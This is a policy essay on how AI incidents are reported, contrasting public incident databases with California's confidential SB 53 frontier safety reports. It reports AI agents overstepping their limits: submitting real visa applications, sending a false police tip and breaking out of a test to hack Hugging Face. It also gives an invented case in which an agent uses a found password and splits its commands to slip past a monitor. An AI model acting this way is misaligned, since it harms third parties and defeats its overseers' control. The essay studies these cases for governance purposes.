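# Public AI incident registers and confidential frontier safety reports

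## What gets reported, and who may read it

AI incident reporting means recording what happened when an AI system caused harm, or nearly did, and sharing the account with people who can learn from it or act on it. Aviation, healthcare and nuclear power have had such systems for decades. AI incident reporting is newer and takes two forms, which have very different readers.

In 2025 the press reported that an AI system had accidentally deleted all of a company's code. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) list the case among recent harms, along with a $25.6 million fraud and a wave of explicit deepfakes. Anyone can submit such a story to the AI Incident Database, a free online collection where readers can look it up years later. Entries name the companies said to have built and run the system.

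The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced general-purpose models, to notify the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days if they lose control of a model and someone is hurt. CalMatters, a news organization that covers California government, explains that the public cannot obtain these reports through records requests and will see only a yearly summary with the names removed.

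### What counts as an incident

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit that people had set for it. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Laws and databases draw the line between the two in different places, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), which compared their wording. The AI Incident Database accepts "near harm" as well as harm. The OECD, whose AI definitions are widely copied, counts only harm that has happened, and the EU's AI Act mostly does the same. Wei and Heim treat a near miss as one kind of incident.

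SB 53 has a narrower term, "critical safety incident", which covers four things:

- someone steals, alters or gets into a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without permission, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

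Only the last can apply when nobody has yet come to harm.

Whether an event counts as an incident can depend on how the definition is worded, as a case from 2026 shows. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a model that the AI company Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. This appears to be a "control incident" under *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary federal guidance issued in October 2026 by the US standards institute NIST and two security agencies, NSA and CISA. ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's term for AI.) The guidance defines a control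 incident as significant uninstructed action by an AI agent that compromises its operator's policies or controls, whether or not it affects any outsider. But the episode seems to fall outside all four of SB 53's categories, because nobody died or was injured and Hoefer's account mentions no deception of the developer. It is unclear whether the 20 unprocessed applications amount to "near harm".

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains, or sets out to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue are "large" frontier developers and have extra duties.

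### Three documents that go by similar names

SB 53 requires three kinds of safety report, which differ in what prompts them and who reads them. People who argue about whether "safety reports" should be public may therefore be talking about different documents.

California requires little in an incident report: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers of general-purpose models can sign to show that they meet the AI Act, asks for far more. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, the report must include a timeline, the harm and the people affected, the chain of events, the model's part in it, the corrective actions and an analysis of the root cause. The developer must report within 2 to 15 days,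 depending on severity, provide updates every four weeks until it has resolved the matter, and submit a final version within 60 days after that. An engineer could learn a good deal from the European report, but the Californian minimum might fill only half a page, so readers could learn little from it even if it were published in full.

Even when no incident has occurred, a large frontier developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models. It must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The law covers three ways this could happen: the model gives expert help with a biological or similar weapon, commits a cyberattack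 or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. The summaries can cover unreleased models, which outsiders have few other ways of learning about.

The last of the three is public from the start. When a frontier developer releases a model, it must post a transparency report on its website, either alone or as part of a longer "system card" or "model card". The report gives the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. They may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must keep the full text for five years. They must also describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow.

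The term "frontier safety report" covers both the incident account and the periodic assessment, which go to the government in confidence. A system card is a different document, and can run to hundreds of pages without describing anything the model did after its release.

### What a records request can reach

Public-records laws, such as the federal Freedom of Information Act and the California Public Records Act, give anyone the right to request documents that a government holds, including reports it has received. The requester describes the record in writing to the agency and need not say why they want it. In California, the agency must then make the record available "unless the record is exempt from disclosure", according to the digest to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 700* (2019). A requester can challenge a refusal in court.

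Public records laws apply to governments, so nobody can use them to compel a private AI company to release its files. But once a company has to report to the state, a journalist, a rival firm or a foreign intelligence service could request the report unless the statute provides otherwise.

An exemption removes a class of records, or particular facts in them, from an agency's duty to disclose. Some exemptions still give the people most concerned access to certain information. An older text of the Public Records Act, which the California Legislature has since reorganized, exempted the investigation and security files of several bodies, including the Office of Emergency Services. But police agencies still had to give crime victims certain information about what had happened to them, according to the digest to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1195* (2013). SB 53, by contrast, exempts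 incident reports, internal-use assessments and whistleblowers' reports in full, and lists nobody who must still receive the basic facts.

California's constitution requires lawmakers to justify any such limit on public access. They said disclosure could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". Part of that concern is about information hazards, which are true information that could help someone cause harm if it spread. For example, a precise account of how an AI agent got out of its test environment helps engineers fix the vulnerability, but it helps an attacker just as much until they fix it.

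An exemption lifts the agency's duty to hand over the record, but does not by itself prohibit anyone from disclosing it. The company remains free to publish its own account at any time. The Legislature separately set a tighter restriction on reports on internal use, which only staff with "a specific need to know" may see.

### Where a report stops

Every report begins inside a company, and many events are never reported outside it. The company first has to notice the event. Hoefer describes another Anthropic case, in which a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. The company detected this in late September, and the police learned of it in early October. Someone then has to decide whether the event meets the legal definition. In the summer of 2026, agents at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke out of an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI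 models. An official of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that this "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The public learned the details from OpenAI and from outside investigators whom the company had let in on limited terms.

Near misses go through a different channel, if they are reported at all. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), the developers' industry body, complains that people confuse incident reporting with information sharing and with incident response. It expects many near misses and odd signals to fall short of the threshold for formal reporting, and thinks voluntary sharing channels suit them better. It adds that broad mandatory triggers could discourage firms from passing on early warnings. The forum speaks for the companies that would have to file, but the distinction is real, because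 information shared through a voluntary channel reaches only the readers its members choose.

Qualifying reports go to an agency. In California, the Cal OES page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal where developers and members of the public can file confidentially. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the appropriate authority within 24 hours. In the EU, reports usually go first to a national regulator. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that, since the EU amended its AI Act in 2026, a defined class of providers reports directly to the AI Office, the EU's central regulator for general-purpose models. The US federal government was still setting up its reporting process in the autumn of 2026. A White House task force had told developers to disclose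 incidents immediately and had put a defense official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the process.

California's attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may send incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but neither is required to. Before sending a report, they must "strongly consider" trade secrets and security. CalMatters points out that even legislators could receive a redacted copy.

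People outside government have fewer ways to see a report. SB 53 gives auditors and academic researchers no right to a copy, and it does not require the developer to tell the people an incident has harmed. The federal guidance goes further, listing coordination with affected parties, government notification and public information sharing as separate practices, but all of them are voluntary. A few readers can compel the company itself to disclose information. In October 2026, Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the state's attorney general had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal order to hand over information. A researcher or a victim cannot issue one, at least not without first filing a lawsuit.

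Everyone else gets a yearly report containing "anonymized and aggregated information", in which the office removes identifying details and gives totals or summaries instead of the individual accounts. The State of California's official listing, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, shows that the first report is due to the Legislature on 1 January 2027.

Dozens of officials may have read a "confidential" report, or only two. Most disputes about secrecy are about how widely a report should be shared and in what form.

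### Two traditions and three positions

The public databases grew out of efforts to document harm that people had already suffered, and they rely on press coverage and volunteers. The OECD's monitor scans news media, while the AI Incident Database also takes submissions from the public, and Wei and Heim note that most of its top contributors come from civil society. The databases' stated aim is usually learning, but Sidhu and colleagues observe that a searchable entry naming a company also puts pressure on it. The name may be what matters most to people who have lost money or a job because of a faulty system.

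Confidential frontier reporting grew from a different concern, about rare and very large events. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) groups frontier AI with civilian nuclear power, aviation and hazardous biological research as "security-critical" sectors, and calls for a legally mandated regime to counter threats to national security. The reports would be meant for officials. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) likewise says that developers and government, with help from independent experts, need a detailed understanding of the risks. Company reporting also has a practical use, because when a model deceives its developer inside a laboratory there may be no victim to contact a newspaper, and a database built from press coverage will miss the event unless the company discloses it.

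Public incident databases and confidential safety reports each leave out information that the other covers. Critics told CalMatters that SB 53's definition of catastrophe excludes discrimination, disinformation and the scoring systems that governments use to deny people benefits. The databases often lack the technical detail that would help prevent similar incidents, according to Wei and Heim.

Three positions have emerged. Supporters of a public register want individual accounts that anyone can read and search. Supporters of confidential reporting want full and frank accounts to go only to officials who can act on them. A mixed regime sends the full report to officials and a reduced or later version to everyone else. California's law attempts a mixed regime, and Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that how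 the state carries it out will matter well beyond its borders.

The three camps disagree largely about matters of fact, such as whether a company that expects publicity would report less or in vaguer words. Wei and Heim found few systems that pursue both learning and accountability, partly because the prospect of a fine can deter the people who know most from reporting. Hoefer similarly argues that a candid report is as useful to a plaintiff as to an engineer. It is also unclear whether researchers or injured people can use a summary that omits names or appears a year late. News of some of the 2026 incidents came through other routes, which bears on whether confidential channels work at all. If officials and companies withhold material, someone must be able to judge whether they had good reason.

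## The case for a public register

People harmed by an AI system's failure can rarely prevent the next one, while the company that could prevent it may lose nothing. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) starts from this mismatch and argues that making failures public gives companies a reason to reduce them. Other advocates stress that injured people could use the reports to seek redress, researchers could use them to compare companies, and anyone could use them to check whether officials had acted.

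Advocates want different kinds of register. In *AI near misses*, an article for the news site Independent Australia, Tsipursky proposes a public register of near misses that the country's new AI Safety Institute could run. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) reports that the Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, has called for a national incident database in the United States. Caroline Jeanmaire, who directs the group's US work, argues mainly that companies could learn from one another's failures. That would not require making the database public.

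### What publication is meant to achieve

People cannot contest a fault they don't know about. Tsipursky writes that governments usually learn of failures after a scandal, an investigation or a court case, by which time people may have lost benefits, jobs or money. Ben Colman, who runs the deepfake-detection company Reality Defender, told Bloomberg Government that the same thing happens in cybersecurity. When companies don't have to announce a breach, only the attackers know about it until customers' data turns up on the dark web.

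In September 2026 the AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page featured Rebecca Green, a patient in Australia who had agreed to let AI software transcribe a urology appointment. The software added to her medical record a false claim that she used psychedelic mushrooms. Her story gives other patients whose doctors use such tools a reason to ask for their own notes.

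Researchers want to compare failures across many companies, because a fault that looks like bad luck at one hospital may turn out to be common. An agency with a confidential file could make the same comparison, but it may lack the staff or not think of the question an outsider would ask. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) adds that when incident records stay inside the developer, outsiders can neither analyze them nor hold the developer accountable, and the developer has little incentive to share what it finds.

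Advocates also worry that if one government office holds the only copy of a report, it can ignore the report without anyone outside knowing. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, a 2025 paper from Stanford, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues favor reporting to government, but they describe a large gap in resources between the agencies and AI companies. The US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million for 2024, while Anthropic had secured $4 billion from Amazon alone. In the EU, reports go to different authorities, and no rule requires anyone to combine or publish them, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). Even officials acting in good faith may not have time to read a report, which then does as little good as if someone had buried it. The US Food and Drug Administration kept many reports of medical-device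 faults out of its public database for years.

The last argument is that a public register gives companies an incentive to improve safety, provided it names them. Allmendinger and colleagues cite two precedents. Injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, and AI companies narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates between groups of people after an independent audit published those gaps. Both precedents are encouraging, but they differ from a public incident register. The mine operators reported to investors in documents that carry legal liability, and the auditors measured the products directly. A database entry that links to a newspaper story probably puts less pressure on a company. Allmendinger and colleagues also note that disclosure holds a company to account only if some readers, such as a regulator or a court, can impose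 consequences.

Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, thinks careful companies would benefit too. He told Bloomberg Government that without good government statistics, the public will blame the whole sector for harm done by its least responsible member. His argument supports counting incidents well, and it would hold even if the government published totals without names.

### How the AI Incident Database works

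McGregor started the database as a spreadsheet in late 2018. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), he writes that AI companies kept repeating one another's mistakes because they had no shared record like those in aviation and nuclear power. The database opened to the public in November 2020. A nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs it.

The site advises people who are unsure whether an event counts to submit it. Human editors then review the submission, and people and software classify it by type, according to McGregor's *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), a talk at a NIST workshop. The editors mostly work from published accounts and do not investigate events themselves, which is why so many titles contain "reportedly" or "allegedly". Readers should treat an entry as a guide to the evidence rather than a finding.

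In the database, an incident is an event, and reports are the articles and documents about it. Each entry gives the incident a number, title and date, lists the organizations involved, and collects the reports. Most reports are news stories, but some come from officials. For example, the entry for Incident 1697 links to a district attorney's statement about a California police officer who used a license-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing. Visitors can also browse by organization or system, so a jobseeker who looks up hiring software could find Amazon's experimental recruiting tool, which allegedly favored men after the company trained it on a decade of résumés.

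The AI Incident Database held 6,173 reports in May 2026, and by late September its newest incident number was 1697. It lists two incident editors, McGregor and Daniel Atherton. Its leaderboard credits Atherton with 902 new incidents, more than half of the total, while anonymous contributors come second with 156. The label "crowd-sourced" therefore overstates how widely the work is shared, and the register that journalists and international bodies rely on depends heavily on what one editor has time to read.

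The AIAAIC Repository similarly relies on people rather than software to select cases. Its full name is the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository, and its scope also includes algorithms and automated systems that might not count as AI, and disputes as well as incidents. That helps people who know that a computer refused them a benefit but can't tell what kind of program it was. The OECD's monitor instead uses software to group news articles about the same event. It is much larger, with about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026, but its records need more cleaning. Allmendinger and colleagues had to screen them to check that harm had occurred and that an AI system had contributed.

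### What people have done with the records

Journalists and statisticians mostly use the database's counts. McGregor says the Guardian relied on the database's analysis when it reported that deepfake fraud had reached an "industrial scale", and that the OECD built its common reporting framework partly on the database's work. Stanford's AI Index, an annual statistical review, publishes the yearly totals. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes how language models sort the database's reports by risk and harm so that policymakers can follow trends.

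Researchers have made more use of the individual entries. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) compiled 1,331 incidents involving children from all three registers, a collection no single company could have supplied.

The study by Allmendinger and colleagues is the best demonstration so far of what named entries make possible. They examined whether companies warn investors about the kinds of harm their AI systems later cause. US law requires listed companies to disclose material risks, those a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers merged the three registers into 9,001 incidents, identified the companies behind each one, and collected 18,229 filings from 328 of those companies. Language models sorted both the incidents and the warnings into 24 types of risk, and people checked samples of the results.

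The researchers had company filings from both before and after 1,901 incidents. In half of these cases, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. Filings covered the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the news media or to democratic processes. For example, Google's parent company, Alphabet, was involved in two incidents in November 2024. Its filings had warned of the type of risk involved when the Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not of the type involved when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%.

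Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Nobody could have made this comparison with anonymous reports, because it requires matching each incident to a particular company's filings. The low figure also suggests that existing disclosure rules are not an adequate substitute for a public register. Companies tell investors about harms likely to cost them money, but a harm spread across society often costs the company nothing.

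### What press coverage leaves out

All three registers rely largely on the news, so they miss much of what the news misses. Mengesha and colleagues, who include McGregor, write that the databases capture only a fraction of AI harms and favor sudden, dramatic events reported in English. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* found the same problem in its own data. When a child slowly becomes dependent on a chatbot, there is rarely an event for a reporter to cover. All 1,331 incidents reached the researchers through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none included a child's own account.

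Editors' choices also affect which incidents a register includes. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) describes noticing reports of faked videos around an election in Kosovo, then searching older local press coverage for cases that foreign media had missed. As a result, about 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The search also shows that many incidents must be missing from countries that no editor has yet examined.

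The same batch had few of the cases that matter most to tenants and jobseekers. Atherton put 27 incidents under scams and impersonation and 25 under political influence. Only five concerned employment, pricing or profiling, including claims about rent-setting software and about a company secretly scoring job applicants. AI probably affects more people in these ways than the count suggests. Someone who loses money to a deepfake knows it and may call the police or a reporter, while a rejected applicant usually receives only a rejection email and may never learn that AI was involved.

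Rising totals are hard to interpret for a related reason. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that the AI Incident Database had recorded more incidents in the first ten months of 2025 than in all of 2024. Mengesha and colleagues explain that a raw count depends on how readily people report incidents, how widely they use AI, and how often each use does harm. A total can therefore rise while the technology becomes safer. The OECD notes that incidents have been getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

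Mengesha and colleagues suggest comparing trends instead, since a constant bias distorts year-to-year comparisons less. But the bias may change. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, points out that public interest in AI first inflates the incident count, and that coverage of individual failures may then decline as AI becomes routine.

It can be hard to tell how many incidents a single entry represents. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged thoughts of suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but estimated that the 12 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. Some entries described one person, while another drew on an OpenAI statement about its users in general. The researchers use such figures only as a minimum,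 which seems right.

The largest gap in press-based registers is in incidents inside AI companies. Between May and July 2026, Atherton filed 11 incidents under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. In September, Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, relayed an Axios report of at least tens of thousands of incidents at OpenAI and other developers, most of them not known to have caused harm outside the companies. The two figures use different definitions, so the difference between them is not a rate of concealment. Still, no press-based register could have included those events before somebody disclosed them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes that even after disclosure, entries drawn from news articles lack activity logs, details of the system and information about the tools an agent used.

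### The reply: make companies report

Advocates can accept all of this and argue that, because volunteers with news alerts cannot see inside companies, the law should require companies to report. Jeanmaire told Bloomberg Government that the government typically learns of AI failures from the media, and that aviation and medicine do not work that way. The Future Society would require reports of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, but would keep reports of near misses and operational failures voluntary. Gailmard and colleagues recommend a similar split, because broad or vague duties could discourage companies from taking part or overwhelm the agency with poor reports.

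Advocates of publication want more than existing laws require. In May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found AI-specific reporting laws only in the EU, California and New York, and New York's law takes effect in 2027. None of the three laws requires the authorities to publish the reports.

The reply is only partly convincing, because compulsory reports would fill the gaps in press coverage just as well if only officials could read them. The weaknesses of today's registers are therefore a strong argument for requiring reports but a weaker one for publishing them. The case for publication has to rest on what outsiders would do with the reports, such as seeking redress, doing research or catching officials who fail to act.

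Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Bloomberg Government that sweeping disclosure rules can backfire and produce information of little use, and that reports could invite lawsuits. He would limit mandatory reporting to critical incidents involving specific capabilities. Jeanmaire argues that taking part would help a company in court, because it could show that it had monitored risks and acted on what it learned.

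McGregor is less sure, even though he founded a database that names companies. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, he shares Hoefer's concern that plaintiffs could use a company's candid reports, and thinks this helps explain why companies have not shared their incidents after eight years of invitations. He calls for "blameless" reporting and advises governments to begin with security incidents, where the politics are easier. He still supports public records, but doubts that companies will contribute to them willingly while each entry could become evidence against them.

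### How California's zero became six

A recent case from California gives some support to the claim that publicity can correct an official record, though it concerns an inventory of systems rather than a register of incidents. A 2023 state law requires the technology department to list every "high-risk automated decision system" that state agencies use or plan to use. The term covers software that assists or replaces human decisions that seriously affect people, such as decisions about access to housing, jobs, health care or education.

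The California Department of Technology emailed 204 agencies, and none of the 198 that replied reported a high-risk system (*High-Risk Automated Decision System*, 2025). In May 2025, CalMatters challenged that answer in *State claims there's zero high-risk AI in California government* (2025). The corrections department had itself reported using software to predict how people would behave after release. The employment department's fraud-detection software had held up payments to 600,000 people in the last week of 2020.

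In June 2026 the state gave a different answer when the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) listed six systems in use. Three assess people in prison or on parole, two monitor students' exams and written work, and one looks for fraud in unemployment claims. Johnson reported in the CalMatters story *California Admits Using High-Risk AI* that the corrections department had already used one of the six, a risk-assessment tool called COMPAS, for at least a decade.

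It is unclear how much credit the press deserves for the longer list. The department attributes it to better questioning. For the second inventory, its staff sent follow-up questions and met the agencies that had reported systems, and they might have done so anyway. But outsiders could show that the first answer, zero, was wrong only because they could read it and compare it with other public documents. If it had gone only to a few officials in confidence, the error might have gone uncorrected for much longer.

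The correction was also incomplete. Agencies still decide for themselves whether a system qualifies, and six withdrew systems they had reported. The law does not cover the courts or the University of California. Because this is an inventory, it also contains little about failures. The COMPAS entry describes the tool's benefits and safeguards but no case in which it misjudged someone. An inventory records only that the state uses fraud detection software, not the 600,000 paused payments that an incident register would have recorded.

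### What a useful entry would contain

The Californian inventory is nonetheless a good model for a public entry, because parts of it give the people affected information they could act on. Its page on the California Static Risk Assessment, which predicts whether someone will be arrested for a felony after release, states that people with the top score of 5 cannot join certain community reentry programs. It also explains that anyone appealing a score must write to the county that supplied the criminal record, because the corrections department cannot change an automated score.

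Tsipursky's proposed entry covers what an inventory leaves out: how the system failed, how someone noticed, what prevented greater harm, what the organization changed, and whether the failure happened again. But it gives only the "type of organisation" involved. A jobseeker who reads that "a large retailer" used faulty screening software cannot tell whether to complain. The AI Incident Database names the organizations but often lacks information about who else was affected, because it relies on press reports.

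Combining the three suggests what a tenant, patient or jobseeker would need to recognize their own case:

- the landlord, clinic, employer or agency that used the system, since this is the name the person knows;
- the product and its maker, because the same fault may have reached other organizations' customers;
- the decision or record affected, such as a rent increase, a medical note or a ranking of applicants;
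- the places involved and the dates on which the fault began and ended;
- which groups of people it affected, and roughly how many;
- what went wrong, in plain language, and what personal data the system used;
- how someone discovered the fault, what the organization changed, and whether the system is still in use;
- whom to ask for a correction or a review, and by what deadline.

A public register does not need to name the people harmed. Press-based registers often name them because the news stories did, but a patient can recognize a faulty transcription tool without learning who else it misdescribed. Tsipursky warns that a register exposing personal data would worsen the problem it was meant to solve.

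The list also leaves out activity logs and step-by-step accounts of how to make a system misbehave, since these could be information hazards. Much of the information an injured person needs is safer to publish, although naming an unfixed fault could still point attackers to it.

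## The case for confidential reports

Supporters of confidential reporting want officials to receive the material that a careful public entry leaves out, such as activity logs and a frank account of how safeguards failed. They think publishing this material could cause more harm, and that companies might never write it down if they expected it to be published.

Supporters of confidential reports give four reasons for secrecy. A report may show attackers a method, expose an unrepaired weakness, reveal trade secrets, or incriminate the company that wrote it. Each reason applies to different facts and for a different length of time, though people often call all of these facts "sensitive information".

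### Four reasons for secrecy

Some reports contain information that could help an attacker. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal by academics, policy researchers and Google DeepMind staff, lists what developers might tell governments about biological risks, including evidence that a model can explain how to make a pandemic pathogen and details of how testers adapted the model to find out. Someone planning an attack could learn from such a report which model to use and how to prepare it. The proposal warns that malicious people could intercept reports, and that even the intended readers could misuse them. Microsoft has a similar concern, and its safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), promises to publish information about its models "with care taken to minimize information hazards" and to protect commercially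 sensitive details.

Publishing a report too soon can also be dangerous. In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes that companies write a "national security case" for each model, arguing that it is safe to release, and alert a government agency within 24 hours of any event that weakens the argument. In Ortega's worked example, someone uses a model to write deceptive emails to an electricity grid's employees, presumably hoping to take the grid down. The developer phones the agency six hours after finding out, and the agency warns the grid and passes the attacker's details to the police. If the developer had posted the same account on a public register, the attacker could have read it.

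In the example, the agency starts an investigation twenty days after the report and finds that the attacker had a new way to get past Llama Guard, a small model that screens requests to the main model and its answers. The agency then orders developers to test for similar gaps before releasing new systems. Several companies may share the weakness, and until they fix it, someone who read a published account of the method might be able to use it against any of them.

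A weakness therefore needs to stay secret only for a time, and the companies at risk should be told about it in the meantime. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, want governments to be able to warn companies that run vulnerable software and, where appropriate, the public.

Trade secrets mainly interest rivals. *Responsible Reporting* accepts that logs of real incidents could reveal commercially sensitive details, but proposes a remedy it calls "differential disclosure". An incident report would describe the dangerous use without giving the model's architecture, training methods, computing power or data. If developers can write a useful report without revealing their most valuable secrets, trade secrecy justifies leaving some things out but is a weak reason to withhold the whole report. Even so, *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper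 on security reporting for AI agents, warns that worries about exposing intellectual property can lead to under-reporting, and cites the difficulty of verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, warned in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) that the value of sharing safety information "erodes quickly" if companies fear regulatory penalties, legal liability or a competitive disadvantage. The forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and they would benefit from legal protection whether or not it made them more candid. The warning also concerns voluntary sharing, where a company can say nothing, so it applies less directly to reports that a law requires.

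People outside the companies make related arguments. Besides Hoefer's point about plaintiffs, *Responsible Reporting* warns that a duty to disclose safety tests could deter some developers from testing rigorously. Arnold and Llerena see the same danger in laws that make companies report the results of risk assessments without saying how thorough the assessments must be. But they propose a minimum standard for the assessments, which doesn't require secrecy.

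Incrimination differs from the other reasons for confidentiality because it directly harms only the company. It affects the public only if fear of it makes reports vaguer or rarer. Other industries have tried to reduce that fear while keeping reporting compulsory. *Beyond Predictable Paths* points out that European aviation law, for example, combines a duty to report with non-punitive treatment of the person reporting.

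Two proposals from 2024 relied on confidentiality to attract companies that mostly had no duty to report. Under *Responsible Reporting*, governments would see everything, including names. Selected outside experts, and developers that contributed their own reports, would see information about risks and safeguards, sometimes without the company's name. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a voluntary federal hub, preferably at NIST, which works closely with companies but has no power to punish them. Its forms would require very little information but invite as much as possible, and the public would often get a less detailed version. California and the EU have since made some reports compulsory. Companies there no longer need persuading to report qualifying events, but they still have considerable control over how much they admit.

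### One report, field by field

An invented report shows how much of a report the concerns about attackers, unrepaired weaknesses and trade secrets cover. Suppose a developer called Calder AI makes an agent, Calder-4, and a power company uses it to clear a backlog of billing complaints. The agent finds an administrator's password in a log file, uses it to get past the limits on its own account, and closes 3,100 customers' accounts. Forty homes lose electricity for two days. Calder's monitor, a second model that reads the agent's commands and blocks dangerous ones, misses commands that the agent split between two files. Two other developers license the same monitor.

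| Field | What Calder writes | What publication would risk | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | The agent acted on 4 March; Calder noticed on 9 March | Embarrassment about the delay | No hazard |
| Company | Calder AI and the power company | Attackers learn whose systems to probe | Until Calder repairs the monitor |
| Model | Calder-4 | Attackers learn which product to probe; rivals learn of it if it is unreleased | Until the repair, or the launch |
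| Harm | 3,100 closed accounts, 40 homes without power | Embarrassment | No hazard |
| People affected | Customers in two towns, with a list of names | Embarrassment from the number; loss of privacy from the names | Indefinitely for the names |
| What the system did | A short summary and a full log of commands | The log teaches the method and may reveal Calder's internal instructions to the agent | Possibly years |
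| Safeguard that failed | The monitor misses split commands | Attackers learn about the gap | Until all three developers close it |
| Repair | A patch on 20 March, and how Calder retrained the monitor | Rivals copy the retraining method; attackers notice anything the patch missed | As long as the method is valuable or a gap remains |

Calder could publish the date, the harm and the number of people affected on the first day without giving an attacker much help. This would also help a customer work out why the lights went off. Publishing the names of the company and the model is riskier at first, but the patch on 20 March removes most of that risk. After that, Calder has a security or commercial reason to withhold only the command log, the retraining method and, until the other two developers catch up, the details of the gap.

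Real reports won't always divide so neatly. A reader who knows the date and has seen local news about the power cut can probably combine the two to guess the company, even if the report omits its name. Some weaknesses also can't be fully repaired. If Calder had published the model's weights, anyone who had downloaded them could keep using the flawed copy. In a case involving a pathogen, a description of what the model did might stay dangerous indefinitely, while people could learn where to look from the model's name alone until the developer had dealt with the problem.

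The harmless fields are also the ones that could incriminate Calder. An attacker learns nothing from the five-day delay, but the customers' lawyers would want to know about it because it bears on whether Calder was watching its agent properly. Concern about attackers can justify withholding the log but not the date, so anyone who wants to keep the whole report secret also has to rely on the argument about candor.

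### Three strengths of confidentiality

The mildest form of confidentiality is to exempt a report from public-records requests, as SB 53 does. This is enough to protect trade secrets and keep sensitive information from attackers, provided the agency keeps its files secure.

Requesters can struggle to get documents even when officials have agreed to cooperate. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government declined to produce key documents about its voluntary testing program, despite an agreement it reached in September with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, after a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act. The documents concern how the government tests models and are not incident reports. But if a requester can be refused documents even after winning an agreement, there is very little hope of obtaining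 reports that a statute exempts as a class.

A stronger law also prevents customers who sue Calder from presenting the report as evidence or obtaining it through discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents.

The strongest form of confidentiality also bars regulators from using a report to impose rules or penalties on the company that filed it, though they may still read it. Calder could then admit that its monitor was weak without giving an agency grounds for a fine.

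Keeping reports from courts and regulators addresses the fear of incrimination. It adds little protection against attackers, because judges can already limit who sees sensitive documents in a case, and regulators can act on a confidential file without publishing it.

### Representative Moran's bill

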